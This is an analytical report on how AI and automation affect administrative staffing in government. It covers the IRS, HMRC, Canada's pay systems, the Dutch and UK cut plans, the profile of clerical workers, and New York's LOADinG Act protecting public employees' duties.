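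For the first few years HMRC cut its costs while maintaining or improving its service. Then in 2014–15 it released 5,600 staff, and calls did not fall as much as it had forecast. Average waiting times tripled the following year. At worst, in autumn 2015, people calling about self-assessment tax returns waited an average of 47 minutes.

HMRC recruited about 2,400 people for its helplines that autumn, and waiting times fell sharply. It had not replaced its technology in those few months, so the shortage of staff was probably the main cause of the delays. The forecast was wrong because even when an online service works well, some users will telephone to check whether they have filled in the form correctly.

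The National Audit Office estimated that telephoning HMRC cost taxpayers £97 million in 2015–16, counting call charges and the value of their time. It calculated that costs to callers had risen by £4 for every £1 that HMRC saved on its telephone service. A department's accounts include only its own saving, so a cut can look efficient to the finance ministry even when it makes the country as a whole worse off.

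### The IRS since 2025

The IRS started 2025 with about 102,000 employees and ended it with about 74,000, a fall of 27%. The January 2026 annual report of the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the IRS who represents taxpayers, gives these figures. Many of those who left had accepted the government's offer of several months' pay if they resigned, whether or not software could do their work.

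Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee in May 2025 that better IT and the AI boom could improve tax collection. By then, thousands of IRS staff had already left or agreed to leave. The IRS did not begin introducing AI agents, from the software company Salesforce, until late in the year, in its legal, appeals and taxpayer advocate offices. Those offices do not process tax returns, so the agents cannot have replaced most of the staff who had left.

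Unlike in the other cases, no particular system was supposed to take over the work of the 28,000 staff who left the IRS. With no launch date and no forecast of files per person to compare with the result, it is harder to say when the plan has failed. The IRS also lost some of the computer specialists it would need to connect new tools to its old systems. AI agents may replace part of the lost capacity, but the staff left before anyone had measured how much.

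### Proving the system before removing the posts

Canada is now replacing Phoenix with a system called Dayforce. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* acknowledges that the Phoenix project "reduced capacity too early". Three organisations will try Dayforce first, starting in 2027. Before each organisation switches, the department will compare the new system's results with the old one's over several pay periods. It also plans fixed points at which it can stop the rollout, and a way to return to the old system if Dayforce fails.

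Managers can use a comparison of this kind to measure how many cases each person can handle with the new software, which the Phoenix planners only guessed at. They can then cut posts to match. If an office of 1,000 planned for its staff to handle twice as many cases, but they handle only 25% more during the trial, it needs 800 people rather than the planned 500. It can reach that number through attrition, while the remaining staff still know how to do the work by hand.

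If Canada had kept the old staffing for two more years, it would have given up about $140 million in expected savings. That is less than 3% of the $5 billion the government later spent on repairs, so the delay would have saved money overall even if it had prevented only a small part of the damage. Goss Gilroy considered it most realistic to expect costs to rise in the first year and savings to follow gradually.

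There are reasonable objections to waiting until the software works before cutting posts. An agency that runs two systems pays for both, and managers who don't want to lose staff can keep asking for another test. Experienced people may also leave as soon as they learn that their posts will be cut, so an agency may have to pay them to stay. The Canadian government has shortened the Dayforce schedule by three years, to 2031, partly to limit the cost of running two payrolls. The Auditor General warned that this leaves less time for testing and for clearing the backlog.

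She also found that the department had no plans to measure whether pay transactions would be cheaper to process with Dayforce than with Phoenix. The department has since agreed to measure this. Without that measurement, Canada could, like SKAT, finish its system and be unable to show what it had saved.

### Why audit reports contain so many failures

Auditors tend to investigate when something has gone wrong. The Canadian auditors justified their Phoenix work by citing the thousands of employees who were not being paid correctly. Rigsrevisionen began its study of debt collection after arrears had risen and EFI had caused significant problems. An agency that cut posts slightly too early and got through a difficult few months would be much less likely to attract an audit.

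Audit reports can greatly overstate how often early cuts fail if auditors are more likely to examine failures. Suppose that 100 agencies cut posts before their software is ready and ten of them fail. If auditors examine eight of the ten failures but only five of the 90 agencies that coped, eight of the 13 audit reports will describe a failure. A reader might conclude that cutting early fails about 60% of the time, when the true rate is 10%.

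The cases in this section therefore can't show how often early cuts go wrong. They are better evidence of how early cuts go wrong, because the auditors had access to internal forecasts, test results and staffing figures that agencies seldom publish. The Swedish audit of automated decisions covered agencies whether or not they were in trouble, and found that their systems mostly worked.

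## Recent employment figures and government staffing plans

Employment figures do not yet show that AI has reduced administrative employment in government. In Britain, the Civil Service has grown. Civil Service World's *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000* (2026) reported in June that full-time equivalent staffing was at its highest since 2005. The 524,000 is probably also a full-time equivalent figure, since the ONS counts 557,000 people. This growth does not rule out an effect from AI, because the Civil Service might have grown faster without it. To find an effect, researchers have to look at which jobs are shrinking, and where.

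### The mix of jobs in US federal agencies

In *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026) used 23 quarters of government personnel records to examine how the mix of jobs in US federal agencies changed between early 2019 and late 2024. Despite the title, they did not measure whether any agency had adopted AI.

They took a score for each occupation's exposure to AI from an index that other economists published in 2021, then averaged the scores across each agency's staff:

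agency's exposure = sum over all occupations of (share of staff in the occupation × the occupation's score)

The scores stay fixed, so an agency's exposure rises only when more of its staff work in high-scoring occupations. If an agency installed an AI system in every office and kept the same people in the same jobs, its exposure would not change.

Pieroni and Rossello Roig compared quarterly changes in exposure with those in the share of routine jobs. They allowed for changes in agency size, average salary and the age, education and length of service of the staff. When an agency's exposure rose by 0.10, the share of routine jobs fell by about 2.0 percentage points and the share of professional and technical jobs rose by about 2.1 points. They found similar results with a different exposure index.

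Much of this pattern may follow from how the measures were built. The study's "routine" category includes blue-collar jobs as well as administrative and clerical ones, and exposure indexes generally score manual jobs low and office jobs high. Suppose an agency with 1,000 staff replaces 100 retiring mechanics, who score −1, with 100 analysts, who score +1. Its average exposure rises by 0.2, while its routine share falls and its professional share rises by ten percentage points each. The agency fits the study's pattern even if it has never used AI and has lost no clerks.

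The direction of the result is also hard to reconcile with AI replacing people. If AI were eliminating the most exposed jobs and nothing else changed, an agency's exposure would fall. In this study, routine jobs declined where exposure rose. Pieroni and Rossello Roig describe the pattern as reallocation rather than displacement and state that their method cannot identify the effect of AI. About two thirds of the quarters they studied preceded ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

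Agencies differed widely. The Air Force, the Navy and Veterans Affairs moved steadily towards more exposed occupations. The Social Security Administration, whose work on benefit claims is closest to the case handling described earlier, moved away from them and then partly back. Software replacing exposed staff could explain the move away, but so could a budget cut or a change in hiring. The Army's exposure jumped in 2020, probably because of a reorganisation or a change in how it classified jobs, according to Pieroni and Rossello Roig.

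### Why job losses are hard to attribute to AI

Findings about private employment may not apply to government. Esposito and Zhang found no difference yet between more and less exposed industries, but they studied firms, which can hire, dismiss and close in ways that a benefits agency can't.

Payroll records can show changes in employment by occupation and age group. If employers let AI do the work they used to give new recruits, we would expect fewer junior office jobs. In government, a hiring freeze produces much the same pattern. For example, an office might have 1,000 clerks, 50 of them under 25, and recruit mostly young people. If it stops hiring for a year and 7% of its staff leave, the total falls to 930. The number under 25 might fall to 30, because some leave, others turn 25 and nobody replaces them. That would be a 40% fall among the youngest workers in an occupation highly exposed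 to AI, though the office had changed only its hiring.

Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI within the same government helps show AI's effect on employment only if hiring freezes and staff cuts apply equally to both groups. Governments usually protect front-line staff. The Dutch government, for example, plans to cut administrative posts but exempt the police and defence. Clerks and policy advisers are more exposed to AI than police officers and soldiers, so the more exposed jobs will shrink faster in the Netherlands even if AI has no effect on staffing there.

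Better evidence would come from comparing similar offices in one agency that faced the same budget but received the software at different times. If posts fell first in the offices that had the software, while every office kept closing the same number of cases to the same standard, automation would be the most likely cause. The Swedish audit of parental benefit came close to this by following one service's caseload, automated share and staff over five years, but it had no comparison group.

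### Federal departures since January 2025

The largest recent fall in administrative employment took place in the United States, and AI did not cause it. The Straits Times compares the Dutch plan with the American reductions and implies that about 300,000 federal employees left their jobs in 2025. The federal government now has just over 2.0 million civilian employees, so roughly one in eight may have left. The 300,000 figure counts everyone who left, including people who would have retired anyway, and does not subtract new hires.

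The departures followed a political decision by President Trump's second administration to reshape the federal workforce through the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led in its early months. The resignation offer that many IRS staff accepted did not depend on whether software could do their work. Such offers appeal to staff such as those close to retirement or with good prospects elsewhere, whereas automating a task removes the staff who did it.

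AI may still have influenced some of the decisions to cut staff. Officials who expected AI to take over routine work may have worried less about losing people, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the AI boom could make up for lost tax staff. Such expectations can explain a cut even if AI has not replaced anyone.

The departures will make later studies harder to interpret. Pieroni and Rossello Roig's data end just before them. Extending the series through 2025 would show large changes in the mix of jobs at many agencies, but these would reflect who took the offers and which programmes the administration disliked. If agencies later use AI to do the work of the people who left, a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all the job losses to AI, even though they happened before the automation.

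### The Dutch plan for 25,000 fewer posts

The Dutch government announced on 26 October 2026 that it would cut about 25,000 full-time jobs in central government. *Dutch government jobs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government expects to save €900 million in 2027, rising to €3.5 billion a year from 2035. Central government had a record 160,000 officials at the end of 2025, 41% more than in 2018, although earlier cabinets had promised to reduce the number.

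Growth of 41% to 160,000 means that there were about 113,500 officials in 2018. Cutting 25,000 would reverse just over half of that seven-year growth and leave 135,000 officials, still 19% more than in 2018. The government employed fewer officials than that before generative AI existed. However, some of the newer officials presumably do work that the state did not do in 2018, so the cut would not simply remove surplus staff.

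The plan, as Stan describes it, does not link any of the 25,000 job cuts to a specific AI system. The cabinet will publish its goals and savings plans for AI in the first quarter of 2027, and details of the cuts will follow in the spring. The state secretary responsible, Eric van der Burg, pointed to non-binding motions in which parliament asked for a 20% rise in government productivity through AI. If the government achieved that and its workload stayed the same, it would need about 17% fewer staff (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83), slightly more than the planned cut of about 15%. But the 20% is a goal parliament chose, and nobody has yet said which systems would achieve it.

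The government has been more specific about other ways to reduce its work. It intends to scrap or simplify at least 500 rules a year, reduce the number of permanent advisory councils (now 28) and advisory committees (now roughly 150), and run far fewer than 400 policy evaluations a year. Fewer evaluations mean less work for the people who organise them, with or without AI. Simpler rules may also make cases easier to automate later.

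Some of the savings must come from something other than salaries. Dividing €3.5 billion by 25,000 posts gives €140,000 a post, far more than most officials cost. At €100,000 each, including pensions and other employment costs, cutting the posts would save €2.5 billion, and the other €1 billion would have to come from elsewhere. The government also plans to sell buildings, provide one desk for every two employees, standardise its IT and buy more goods jointly. Little of the €900 million for 2027 can come from AI, since the government will only just have published its AI goals.

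The government could make the overall cut without dismissals by not replacing everyone who leaves. Spread over nine years, the cut is about 1.9% a year, so if 7% of staff left annually, the government could still replace almost three quarters of them. This would be harder in some departments, which Stan reports could lose 45% or even 60% of their staff. A department that lost 7% a year and hired nobody for nine years would shrink by 48%. That would be enough for a 45% cut, but would leave the department with almost no one with less than nine years' experience. To cut 60%, it would also have to move people elsewhere or dismiss them.

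### British savings without a price for AI

The UK government has limited administrative spending rather than the number of posts. The 2025 Spending Review told departments to cut their administration budgets by at least 11% in real terms by 2028–29 and 16% by 2029–30, according to the National Audit Office (NAO). These budgets mainly pay for headquarters work, such as policy, finance and personnel, and exclude the cost of most staff who deal directly with the public.

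Civil Service World's *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates* explains how researchers translated the savings into job cuts. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research body, assumed that public sector pay would rise 0.5% a year faster than prices and calculated that administrative headcount would have to fall by 18%. The Institute for Government then used the administrative pay bill of £11.2 billion and the cost of employing a median civil servant to estimate a cut of 29,000 to 40,000 jobs. Since 18% of the pay bill is about £2 billion, this estimate implies that each job costs £50,000 to £70,000.

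Both institutes' calculations give the number of staff departments will no longer be able to afford, and neither includes an estimate of what software can do. The cuts also fall largely outside the claims centres, which are where small time savings can most easily be turned into fewer posts.

So far, departments have relied on paying people to leave. The NAO expects over 8,500 civil servants to leave under current schemes by the end of March 2027, at a cost of £536 million, or about £63,000 each. If a post costs £50,000 to £70,000 a year, the savings cover the payment in roughly a year, provided the post is not refilled. But 8,500 is less than a third of even the lower estimate of the number of posts that must be cut. According to an analysis published by Civil Service World, voluntary redundancy is unlikely to produce an 18% reduction.

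Cabinet Office statistics from August 2026 suggest that attrition is slowing. Voluntary exits, which departments pay for, quadrupled in a year, but total departures fell and staff turnover was at a five-year low. When fewer people leave of their own accord, a department has to pay more staff to go or wait longer for its savings.

In October 2026 the government announced that departments had made £16 billion of "efficiencies and savings" in 2025–26. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) shows where the savings came from.

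| Department | Efficiencies (£m) | Savings (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Social Care | 6,355 | 3,993 |
| Education | 984 | 1,152 |
| Work and Pensions | 417 | 31 |
| HM Revenue and Customs | 137 | 0 |
| Housing, Communities and Local Government | 7 | 588 |
| All departments | 9,192 | 7,231 |

Health accounts for 63% of the total. The two departments with the largest clerical operations, which pay benefits and collect taxes, account for less than 4%. Like earlier government totals, this one combines cheaper work, extra output and abandoned spending plans, so it can't show how many jobs software replaced. The Straits Times notes that the announcement mentioned AI in several places but gave no sum for it.

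The Institute for Government made a related complaint in *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* and asked the chancellor, John Healey, to publish as much detail as the previous government had. HM Treasury describes its publication as a one-off. From 2026–27, large departments will report on efficiency in their own annual accounts, so anyone who wants a national figure will have to compile it from those accounts.

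The UK government's 2025 efficiency plans record that its own Department for Science, Innovation and Technology judged departments' digital and AI savings to be credible in aggregate, as long as departments kept investing, particularly in basic systems. That condition matters because a department short of money may find it easier to postpone a new records system than to dismiss staff. In Harvey-Rich's *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions*, published before the October Budget, the Institute for Fiscal Studies warned against seeking further efficiency savings when departments already had ambitious plans to carry out.

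### Where the work goes when the posts go

Some announced job cuts include transfers, which move staff without removing any work. The Cabinet Office said in 2025 that it would lose 2,100 jobs, but The Independent reported that 900 of these were transfers to other parts of central government. The Civil Service as a whole would therefore shrink by at most 1,200.

Devolution could have the same effect on a larger scale. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, wants to give regional mayors more powers. *Healey sets October date for Autumn Budget* (Dunton, 2026) quotes the government's policy paper as saying that this will mean "a smaller and more strategic civil service". If a mayor's office took over assessing grant applications from a ministry, local government would employ the assessors instead. Civil Service statistics would show a fall, and only a count of the whole public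 sector would show that the jobs still existed.

The Scottish Government published a plan in August 2026 for a smaller and "less process-driven" organisation. Its top official, Joe Griffin, said that some roles, including leadership roles, would not be refilled when people left, according to Civil Service World's *Scottish Government* (2026). Less process could mean that software handles the forms or that officials stop asking for them. Otherwise, the remaining staff will have to take on the work of those who leave.

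Of the British cases, the Department for Business and Trade's restructure has the most explicit link to AI. *Technology cannot replace trust* (2026), an opinion article in Civil Service World, criticises this "AI-enabled" restructure, objects to change "by stealth" and argues that departments should involve their staff in reform. The term "AI-enabled" does not specify how many posts depend on AI, or on which system.

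The same department's trial of Copilot in late 2024 found no firm evidence that the assistant had made the department more productive, so the department can't use the trial to justify removing posts. The result doesn't show that the restructure will fail either, because AI has improved a great deal since then. The department would need newer measurements for each team, but much of its work, such as advising ministers on trade, has no simple unit of output.

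### Canada and France

Canada also plans a general staff reduction. Its November 2025 federal budget set a target of cutting the public service from a peak of about 368,000 people to about 330,000 by 2028–29. The target covers the whole workforce, so it does not depend on any one system taking over the work of particular offices.

The reduction has already created clerical work at the Pay Centre, which has to settle the pay of everyone who leaves. The centre is also the clearest Canadian example of a reversed staffing cut, because the government had to rebuild its pay workforce after the Phoenix pay system failed.

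France has publicly taken the opposite position. In June 2026 its government said it was giving an AI assistant to all public sector workers after a ten-month trial in which users saved modest amounts of time. The Straits Times reports that the government will not accept an AI that replaces civil servants or dehumanises the state's relations with citizens.

The French position links no job cuts to AI, so staff have less reason to hide how much time the assistant saves them. But it protects jobs less than it appears to, because a finance ministry can leave a post empty when the budget is tight, and colleagues can then use the assistant to cover the work. The state then employs one person fewer, even though nobody was dismissed and officials can truthfully say that no AI replaced anyone. The IRS's 1990 job guarantee left a similar gap for seasonal staff.

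### Whether firm targets force reform

Supporters of targets argue that governments will not turn saved time into savings unless someone makes them. The theoretical part of Pieroni and Rossello Roig's study gives a reason for this. In their model, the head of an agency weighs four things:

benefit to the head = value of a larger agency + value of good results − costs − political cost of using AI

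In the model, an agency's size is its staff plus θ times its AI, where θ reflects how far new technology helps to justify a budget. If θ is zero, because the finance ministry looks only at staff numbers, an agency head who replaces 100 clerks with software runs a smaller agency and has a weaker claim to money the following year. Elected politicians lose support whenever staff numbers visibly change, so both they and the agency head may leave posts unchanged even when software could do the work. A budget cut changes the agency head's choice, because the agency can no longer afford to keep everyone.

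The Dutch record partly supports this. Earlier cabinets promised a smaller government but didn't enforce it, and staff numbers rose by 41%. A fixed annual saving is harder to ignore and gives ministers a reason to abolish rules and committees they might otherwise tolerate. The Tony Blair Institute argues, more optimistically, that governments can largely choose how fast they gain from AI. On that view, waiting for proof in every office would mainly delay the benefit.

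Britain's experience is evidence against setting targets for staff numbers. After 2010 the government cut 54,000 civil servants in 18 months, more than it had managed in four years in the 1980s, according to the Institute for Government's *Study shows government will struggle to make more cuts*. The Civil Service had 566,000 people in September 2004, according to *Chart of the week* (2026) from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. It fell to about 418,000 by 2016 and has since grown to 557,000, regaining about 94% of the loss. Brexit and the pandemic explain much of the growth, but cutting posts had not given departments a way to take on new duties without hiring.

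In 2022 ministers set their next target, which was to remove 91,000 civil service posts and save £3.5 billion. Clyne warned in *Civil service cuts will force ministers to choose between painful options* that a crude approach would lead to false economies. Rishi Sunak abandoned the target later that year, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service has fat to cut*. His chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, capped the headcount in 2023, and the Labour government lifted the cap soon after the 2024 election.

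The Institute for Government concludes that headcount targets do not work and distort decisions. For example, a manager who has to cut 100 posts could cut 100 clerks on £35,000, saving £3.5 million in salaries, or 100 senior staff on £70,000, saving £7 million. Either choice meets the target. Clerks tend to leave more often and are easier to do without for a few months, so the manager may lose the people who process cases and keep the more expensive senior staff. If the target is to save £3.5 million, the manager can instead cut 50 senior posts, or cancel a contract and cut no staff. The Institute therefore prefers targets in "pounds not people", and it welcomed the decision to set the 2025 savings in money.

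If the software is not ready in time, departments can still meet a budget target by reducing services, and the Institute for Government has urged ministers to admit that a smaller Civil Service will do less. It hoped that the government's first long-term workforce plan would connect budgets with future demand and the savings available from AI. In its October 2026 article *John Healey needs a reality check on civil service cuts*, however, the Institute was still calling for ambitious announcements to be backed up.

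The critics have the better evidence on headcount targets, which British governments have repeatedly missed, dropped or reversed. It is too early to judge budget limits, because the British ones run until 2029–30 and the Dutch ones until 2035. Supporters of these limits are right that saving staff time rarely reduces spending by itself. But a government that sets a limit years ahead, before it knows what its systems can do, is making the same kind of forecast as the planners of Phoenix. It needs a way to change the limit if the systems fall short.

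If the Dutch cabinet's AI plan, due in early 2027, specifies the systems, the offices that will use them and the number of cases each person should then be able to handle, outsiders will be able to check the forecast before most of the 25,000 posts have gone. If the plan gives only a percentage for each ministry, the posts may well disappear on schedule without anyone knowing how many of them AI replaced.

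## Who holds the exposed jobs and what public employees report

When a government clerk loses a job to software or a budget limit, age, savings and home town affect how hard it is to find another. Official statistics describe clerical staff fairly well, but there is much less evidence on how AI has changed their work, because surveys of AI users have mostly reached people in higher grades.

### Age, sex, pay and location

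The two most junior Civil Service grades in Britain, administrative assistant and administrative officer, are the closest official match to clerical staff. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Statistics data browser (2025)* shows 131,065 people in these grades in March 2025. The table compares them with executive officers, one grade higher.

| | Administrative assistants and officers | Executive officers |
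|---|---|---|
| Staff, March 2025 | 131,065 | 138,410 |
| Women | 55% | 56% |
| Aged 50 or over | 41% | 39% |
| Aged 60 or over | 17% | 13% |
| Based in London | 9% | 15% |
| Median salary, April 2026 | £28,020 | £32,140 |

The two junior grades include 21,630 people aged 60 or over. Because many work part-time, they do the work of about 17,250 full-time employees, or 15% of the grades' total working hours. Departments could cut that much over several years by not replacing people who retire, but only if the retirements happened in offices where software had reduced the work.

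The median age in these grades was about 45. A year later, the median for the whole Civil Service was 43 (Markson, 2026, *Young folks*).

Junior staff earn about three quarters of the Civil Service median, which the Cabinet Office puts at £37,820. A clerk who moves up to executive officer gains roughly £4,100 a year, or 15%. Redeployment to that grade is a promotion, so a department that wants to save money may be reluctant to offer it to everyone whose post has gone.

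Women hold 55% of the junior posts, almost the same as their 54.7% share of the whole Civil Service in the Cabinet Office's 2026 figures, so an even cut across the two grades would hardly change the balance between men and women. But these grades cover more than one occupation. According to the Cabinet Office, male and female administrative officers have almost the same median salary, while the men's mean is about £2,300 higher, so a minority of men must be in better-paid posts. Some of them may be prison staff, in which case women hold more than 55% of the clerical jobs.

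In Britain, where these junior staff work may matter more than their sex. The Cabinet Office counts only 11,270 of them in London, the country's largest job market.

The American federal figures are based on occupation and show a clearer difference. OPM's *FY25 Federal Equal Opportunity Recruitment Program (FEORP) Annual Report* (2026) classes 11.7% of permanent federal staff as clerical in September 2025, or about 256,000 people. Women held 62.0% of the clerical posts but 45.7% of all posts. Black employees held more than a quarter of the clerical posts and 18.3% of all posts. Employees with a disability held 14.8% of the clerical posts and 12.5% of all posts. Cuts that fell mainly on clerks would therefore affect all three groups more than cuts spread evenly across the government.

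### How easily clerks could find other work

Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) scored 356 occupations for "adaptive capacity", meaning how well their workers could cope with losing a job and find another, which exposure scores don't measure. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published the paper, *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*.

The score has four components:

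- **Savings.** The median wealth that workers could use quickly, excluding homes, vehicles and businesses and after subtracting unsecured debt.
- **Transferable skills.** How closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are large or growing.
- **Local job market.** How many workers there are per square mile in the places where people in the occupation work.
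- **Age.** The share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The researchers expressed each component in standard deviations from the average, so that dollars, ages and densities were comparable, and then averaged them with equal weight:

average = (savings + skills + local job market − share aged 55 or over) ÷ 4

If workers in an occupation are 0.6 standard deviations below average on savings, 0.2 below on skills and 0.8 below on the local job market, and the share of older workers is 0.8 above average, that last figure is subtracted and the occupation's average is (−0.6 − 0.2 − 0.8 − 0.8) ÷ 4 = −0.6. The researchers then ranked the occupations by this average, weighted by employment, so an occupation that scores 18 out of 100 ranks above occupations that employ 18% of US workers.

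Benefit clerks score 18, as do tax examiners and collectors. Court, municipal and licence clerks score 11, secretaries 14 and general office clerks 22. Financial analysts, who are about as exposed to AI as office clerks, score 99.

Manning and colleagues attribute the low scores of clerical workers to modest savings, skills that transfer to few other jobs, and narrower prospects of re-employment. Savings let people wait for a suitable job instead of taking the first offer. Age also matters. After the 2008 recession, people aged 55 to 64 who had lost a job were about 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44. Clerks' skills may be even less useful in finding new work than the score reflects, because a benefit clerk's skills best match other clerical jobs, whose work AI can also do.

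Across the US economy, 37.1 million people work in the most exposed quarter of jobs. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity, such as software development and law. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and 86% of them are women. Most of these 6.1 million are clerical or administrative workers, but only a minority work for government. Benefit clerks, tax examiners, and court, municipal and licence clerks together number about 380,000.

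Government clerical jobs help explain where the vulnerable workers live. Manning and colleagues found high concentrations of these workers in college towns and state capitals, including Springfield in Illinois, Carson City in Nevada and Frankfort in Kentucky. But the differences between areas are modest. The vulnerable share of employment ranges from 2.4% to 6.9%, and is between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine out of ten areas.

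The index measures how hard it would be to recover from losing a job, not how likely the loss is. It leaves out union membership, which could matter a lot in government if union agreements give displaced staff first claim on vacancies. It also relies on evidence from job losses that were small relative to the local economy. If a state government cut 500 clerks at once in a small capital, the clerks would compete with one another for the few office jobs outside government, and even those with good scores could struggle.

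### What staff and their unions report

The UK government's Copilot survey provides almost no evidence of what clerks think, because only 14 of its responses came from administrative assistants. They make up about 3% of the Civil Service, so a representative survey of that size would have included more than 200. Either few of them had Copilot or few of those who had it replied. The survey's findings on satisfaction and time savings therefore come almost entirely from people in other jobs.

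Public-sector unions represent many clerks, though they also have an interest in keeping their members' jobs. A dispute in Nassau County, New York, shows how automation can hurt staff without layoffs. *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical account from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, reports that the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA) filed a complaint against the district attorney's office in September 2025. The union alleged that automated systems had taken over case data entry from its members, reducing their overtime without negotiation. It held a "Rally Against the Bot" the following month.

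Losing overtime can be a serious pay cut for a junior employee. Someone who normally works 40 hours a week plus four hours of overtime at time and a half earns the equivalent of 46 hours' pay. If software removes the overtime, she loses 13% of her pay, but employment figures do not change.

Unions have also raised concerns about the quality of decisions. NYSUT (2025), New York's main teachers' union, argued that human decisions should come before automation when the results could alter people's lives. Empire Center's *Unions Reprogram NYS to Do Less With More* calls many such arguments pretexts and quotes an officer of another union, the Public Employees Federation (PEF): "We need to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI systems." But people who want to keep their jobs can still be right about the software. Canada's pay advisers also had jobs to lose, and the government turned out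 to need their knowledge.

### Harder cases and fewer beginners

When software takes the simple cases, the remaining work becomes more demanding. In the earlier example, verifying an applicant's income took two minutes in nine claims out of ten and an hour in the tenth. In a seven-hour day, a clerk would get through about five difficult claims and 48 easy ones. If software took all the easy ones, she would handle seven difficult claims a day.

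The clerk would have 30% more conversations with people whose employer has closed or whose payslips conflict, with no short tasks in between. Some clerks would find this more interesting, and others would find it exhausting. A manager who still counted completed claims would see the clerk's output fall from 53 a day to seven and might conclude that she had become less productive.

Higher pay could compensate employees for the harder work. If their grade and salary stay the same, the agency gets more skilled work but may find it harder to keep staff.

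New clerks learn by handling simple cases. A trainee who has processed several hundred ordinary rent claims knows what a normal payslip looks like, which helps her notice a false one. When software processes those claims instead, trainees lose that practice but still need the skill. The loss may not show for years, while experienced staff remain to handle the difficult cases.

Tools that help a clerk with a case threaten training less than tools that handle the case without the clerk, and they may help beginners most. The Manhattan Institute cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which a generative AI assistant raised productivity by 14% on average, with the largest gains among novices. The Irish central bank found a similar pattern in its experiment with documents. However, novices may become more productive by copying an assistant's answers and still learn little from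 them.

An agency could give trainees some easy cases. If software decides 100,000 claims a year and trainees also work through 5% of them at 20 minutes each, the trainees' work would take about 1,700 hours, or about one full-time post. Comparing their decisions with the software's would also provide the kind of random check that Swedish auditors found missing.

Agencies can run short of new staff for reasons other than AI. OPM reports that the US Social Security Administration hired 365 people in the 2025 financial year, during a government-wide hiring freeze, down from 1,667 the year before. The agency will therefore have few people with two or three years' experience later in the decade, regardless of what its software can do by then.

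### Protecting the person or protecting the task

Protections for public employees differ mainly in whether they restrict what happens to the person or what happens to the work.

| Protection | What it restricts | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| IRS promise of 1990 | Dismissing or downgrading permanent staff | Automate their work and retrain them |
| Negotiation, as the Nassau County union demanded | Moving members' work to software without talks | Automate on agreed terms |
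| French government's position in 2026 | Replacing civil servants with AI | Leave posts empty when people go |
| New York's LOADinG Act | Displacing staff and transferring their existing duties to AI | Use simpler software, or use AI for new duties |

Consultation is weaker than any of these because staff can object but not refuse. Its value depends on timing, since managers can still change the design if they ask clerks about exceptions before buying the software.

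Procedural rules can also backfire, as Canada's layoff rules did when they made it hard to postpone the launch of Phoenix.

### The text of New York's LOADinG Act

The Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act is unusual because it protects tasks as well as people. It began in 2023 as a bill about disclosure and human review of automated decisions. According to the Manhattan Institute, the protections for workers appeared only three days before both houses passed the bill in June 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and signed an extensive rewrite two months later.

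In a statement quoted by PEF (2025), Hochul wrote that workers should have an opportunity to help shape AI and to benefit from it.

Under the New York State Senate's text of the rewrite, the use of an AI system must not result in the "discharge, displacement or loss of position" of state employees, including partial displacement such as a cut in wages, benefits or non-overtime hours. It also must not result in the transfer to an AI system of "existing duties and functions currently performed by employees".

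The second prohibition is much broader than the first. Suppose an agency lets an AI agent decide simple licence applications and moves the ten clerks who used to decide them to the telephone enquiry team, with the same pay and hours. Nobody has lost a job, so the agency may have complied with the first prohibition, but it has broken the second. The IRS promise of 1990 would have allowed this arrangement.

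It is less clear whether the law allows attrition. If a clerk retires and the agency leaves her post empty, no employee has lost a position. Giving her duties to AI the next day would probably still be an unlawful transfer, because an employee was performing them until then. If the post had been empty for a year, the agency could argue that nobody "currently" performed its duties. The Manhattan Institute reads the rule as barring attrition, but notes that the law does not define its key terms and that no court has interpreted them.

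The definition of an AI system narrows both prohibitions. It excludes basic calculations, "basic automation" and software that follows predefined "if this, then that" rules. It also covers only systems that would control or meaningfully influence matters such as people's safety, welfare or rights. An agent that decides benefit claims is clearly covered, but a tool that only sorts attachments might not be, and robotic process automation probably isn't.

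The software behind Sweden's parental benefit decisions would probably also be exempt, although it reduced the need for caseworkers. A New York agency that wanted fewer clerks would therefore have a legal reason to choose fixed-rule software over generative AI. Fixed rules may suit eligibility calculations, but the law does not protect clerks from fixed-rule software, which has the longest record of replacing them.

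The original act also banned the transfer of future duties, but the rewrite removed that ban. If New York creates a new allowance in 2027, an agency could design it to run on AI and never hire clerks for it. The law therefore protects existing work much better than it protects school-leavers who might have applied for new posts.

Legislators extended the protections to schools and public universities in December 2025. Another amendment, signed on 13 February 2026 according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831* (2026), added counties, cities, towns and villages. CSEA's *Legislative Victory* (2026) says that AI can neither displace members nor take over their existing duties. This fairly summarizes the two prohibitions, but they might not protect a member whose work goes to rule-based software.

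When the union in the Nassau County dispute complained, the act did not yet cover local employers, so the union relied on its contract and on bargaining law. The Manhattan Institute argues that a union could now also cite the act in a similar complaint. Lost overtime would not count as partial displacement, because the act's wording refers to non-overtime hours. The union would have to rely on the ban on transferring duties and show that the software was more than basic automation.

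Both the state and local protections expire on 1 July 2028, according to the New York State Senate's text of the later amendment.

### Cooperation and surplus posts

Programmers need to learn from clerks which forms usually arrive incomplete and which rules the official manual gets wrong. A clerk who expects to lose her job has little reason to tell them and good reason to look for another employer. This is the main argument that job protections help automation, and it was part of the IRS's reasoning in 1990.

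Some evidence suggests that staff cooperate more when they feel secure in their jobs. The IRS found new posts for most of the first staff it displaced, whereas many Canadian pay advisers started looking for other jobs once they received layoff notices. But nobody compared similar offices with and without a job guarantee, so we can't tell from these cases how much more staff cooperate when they feel secure.

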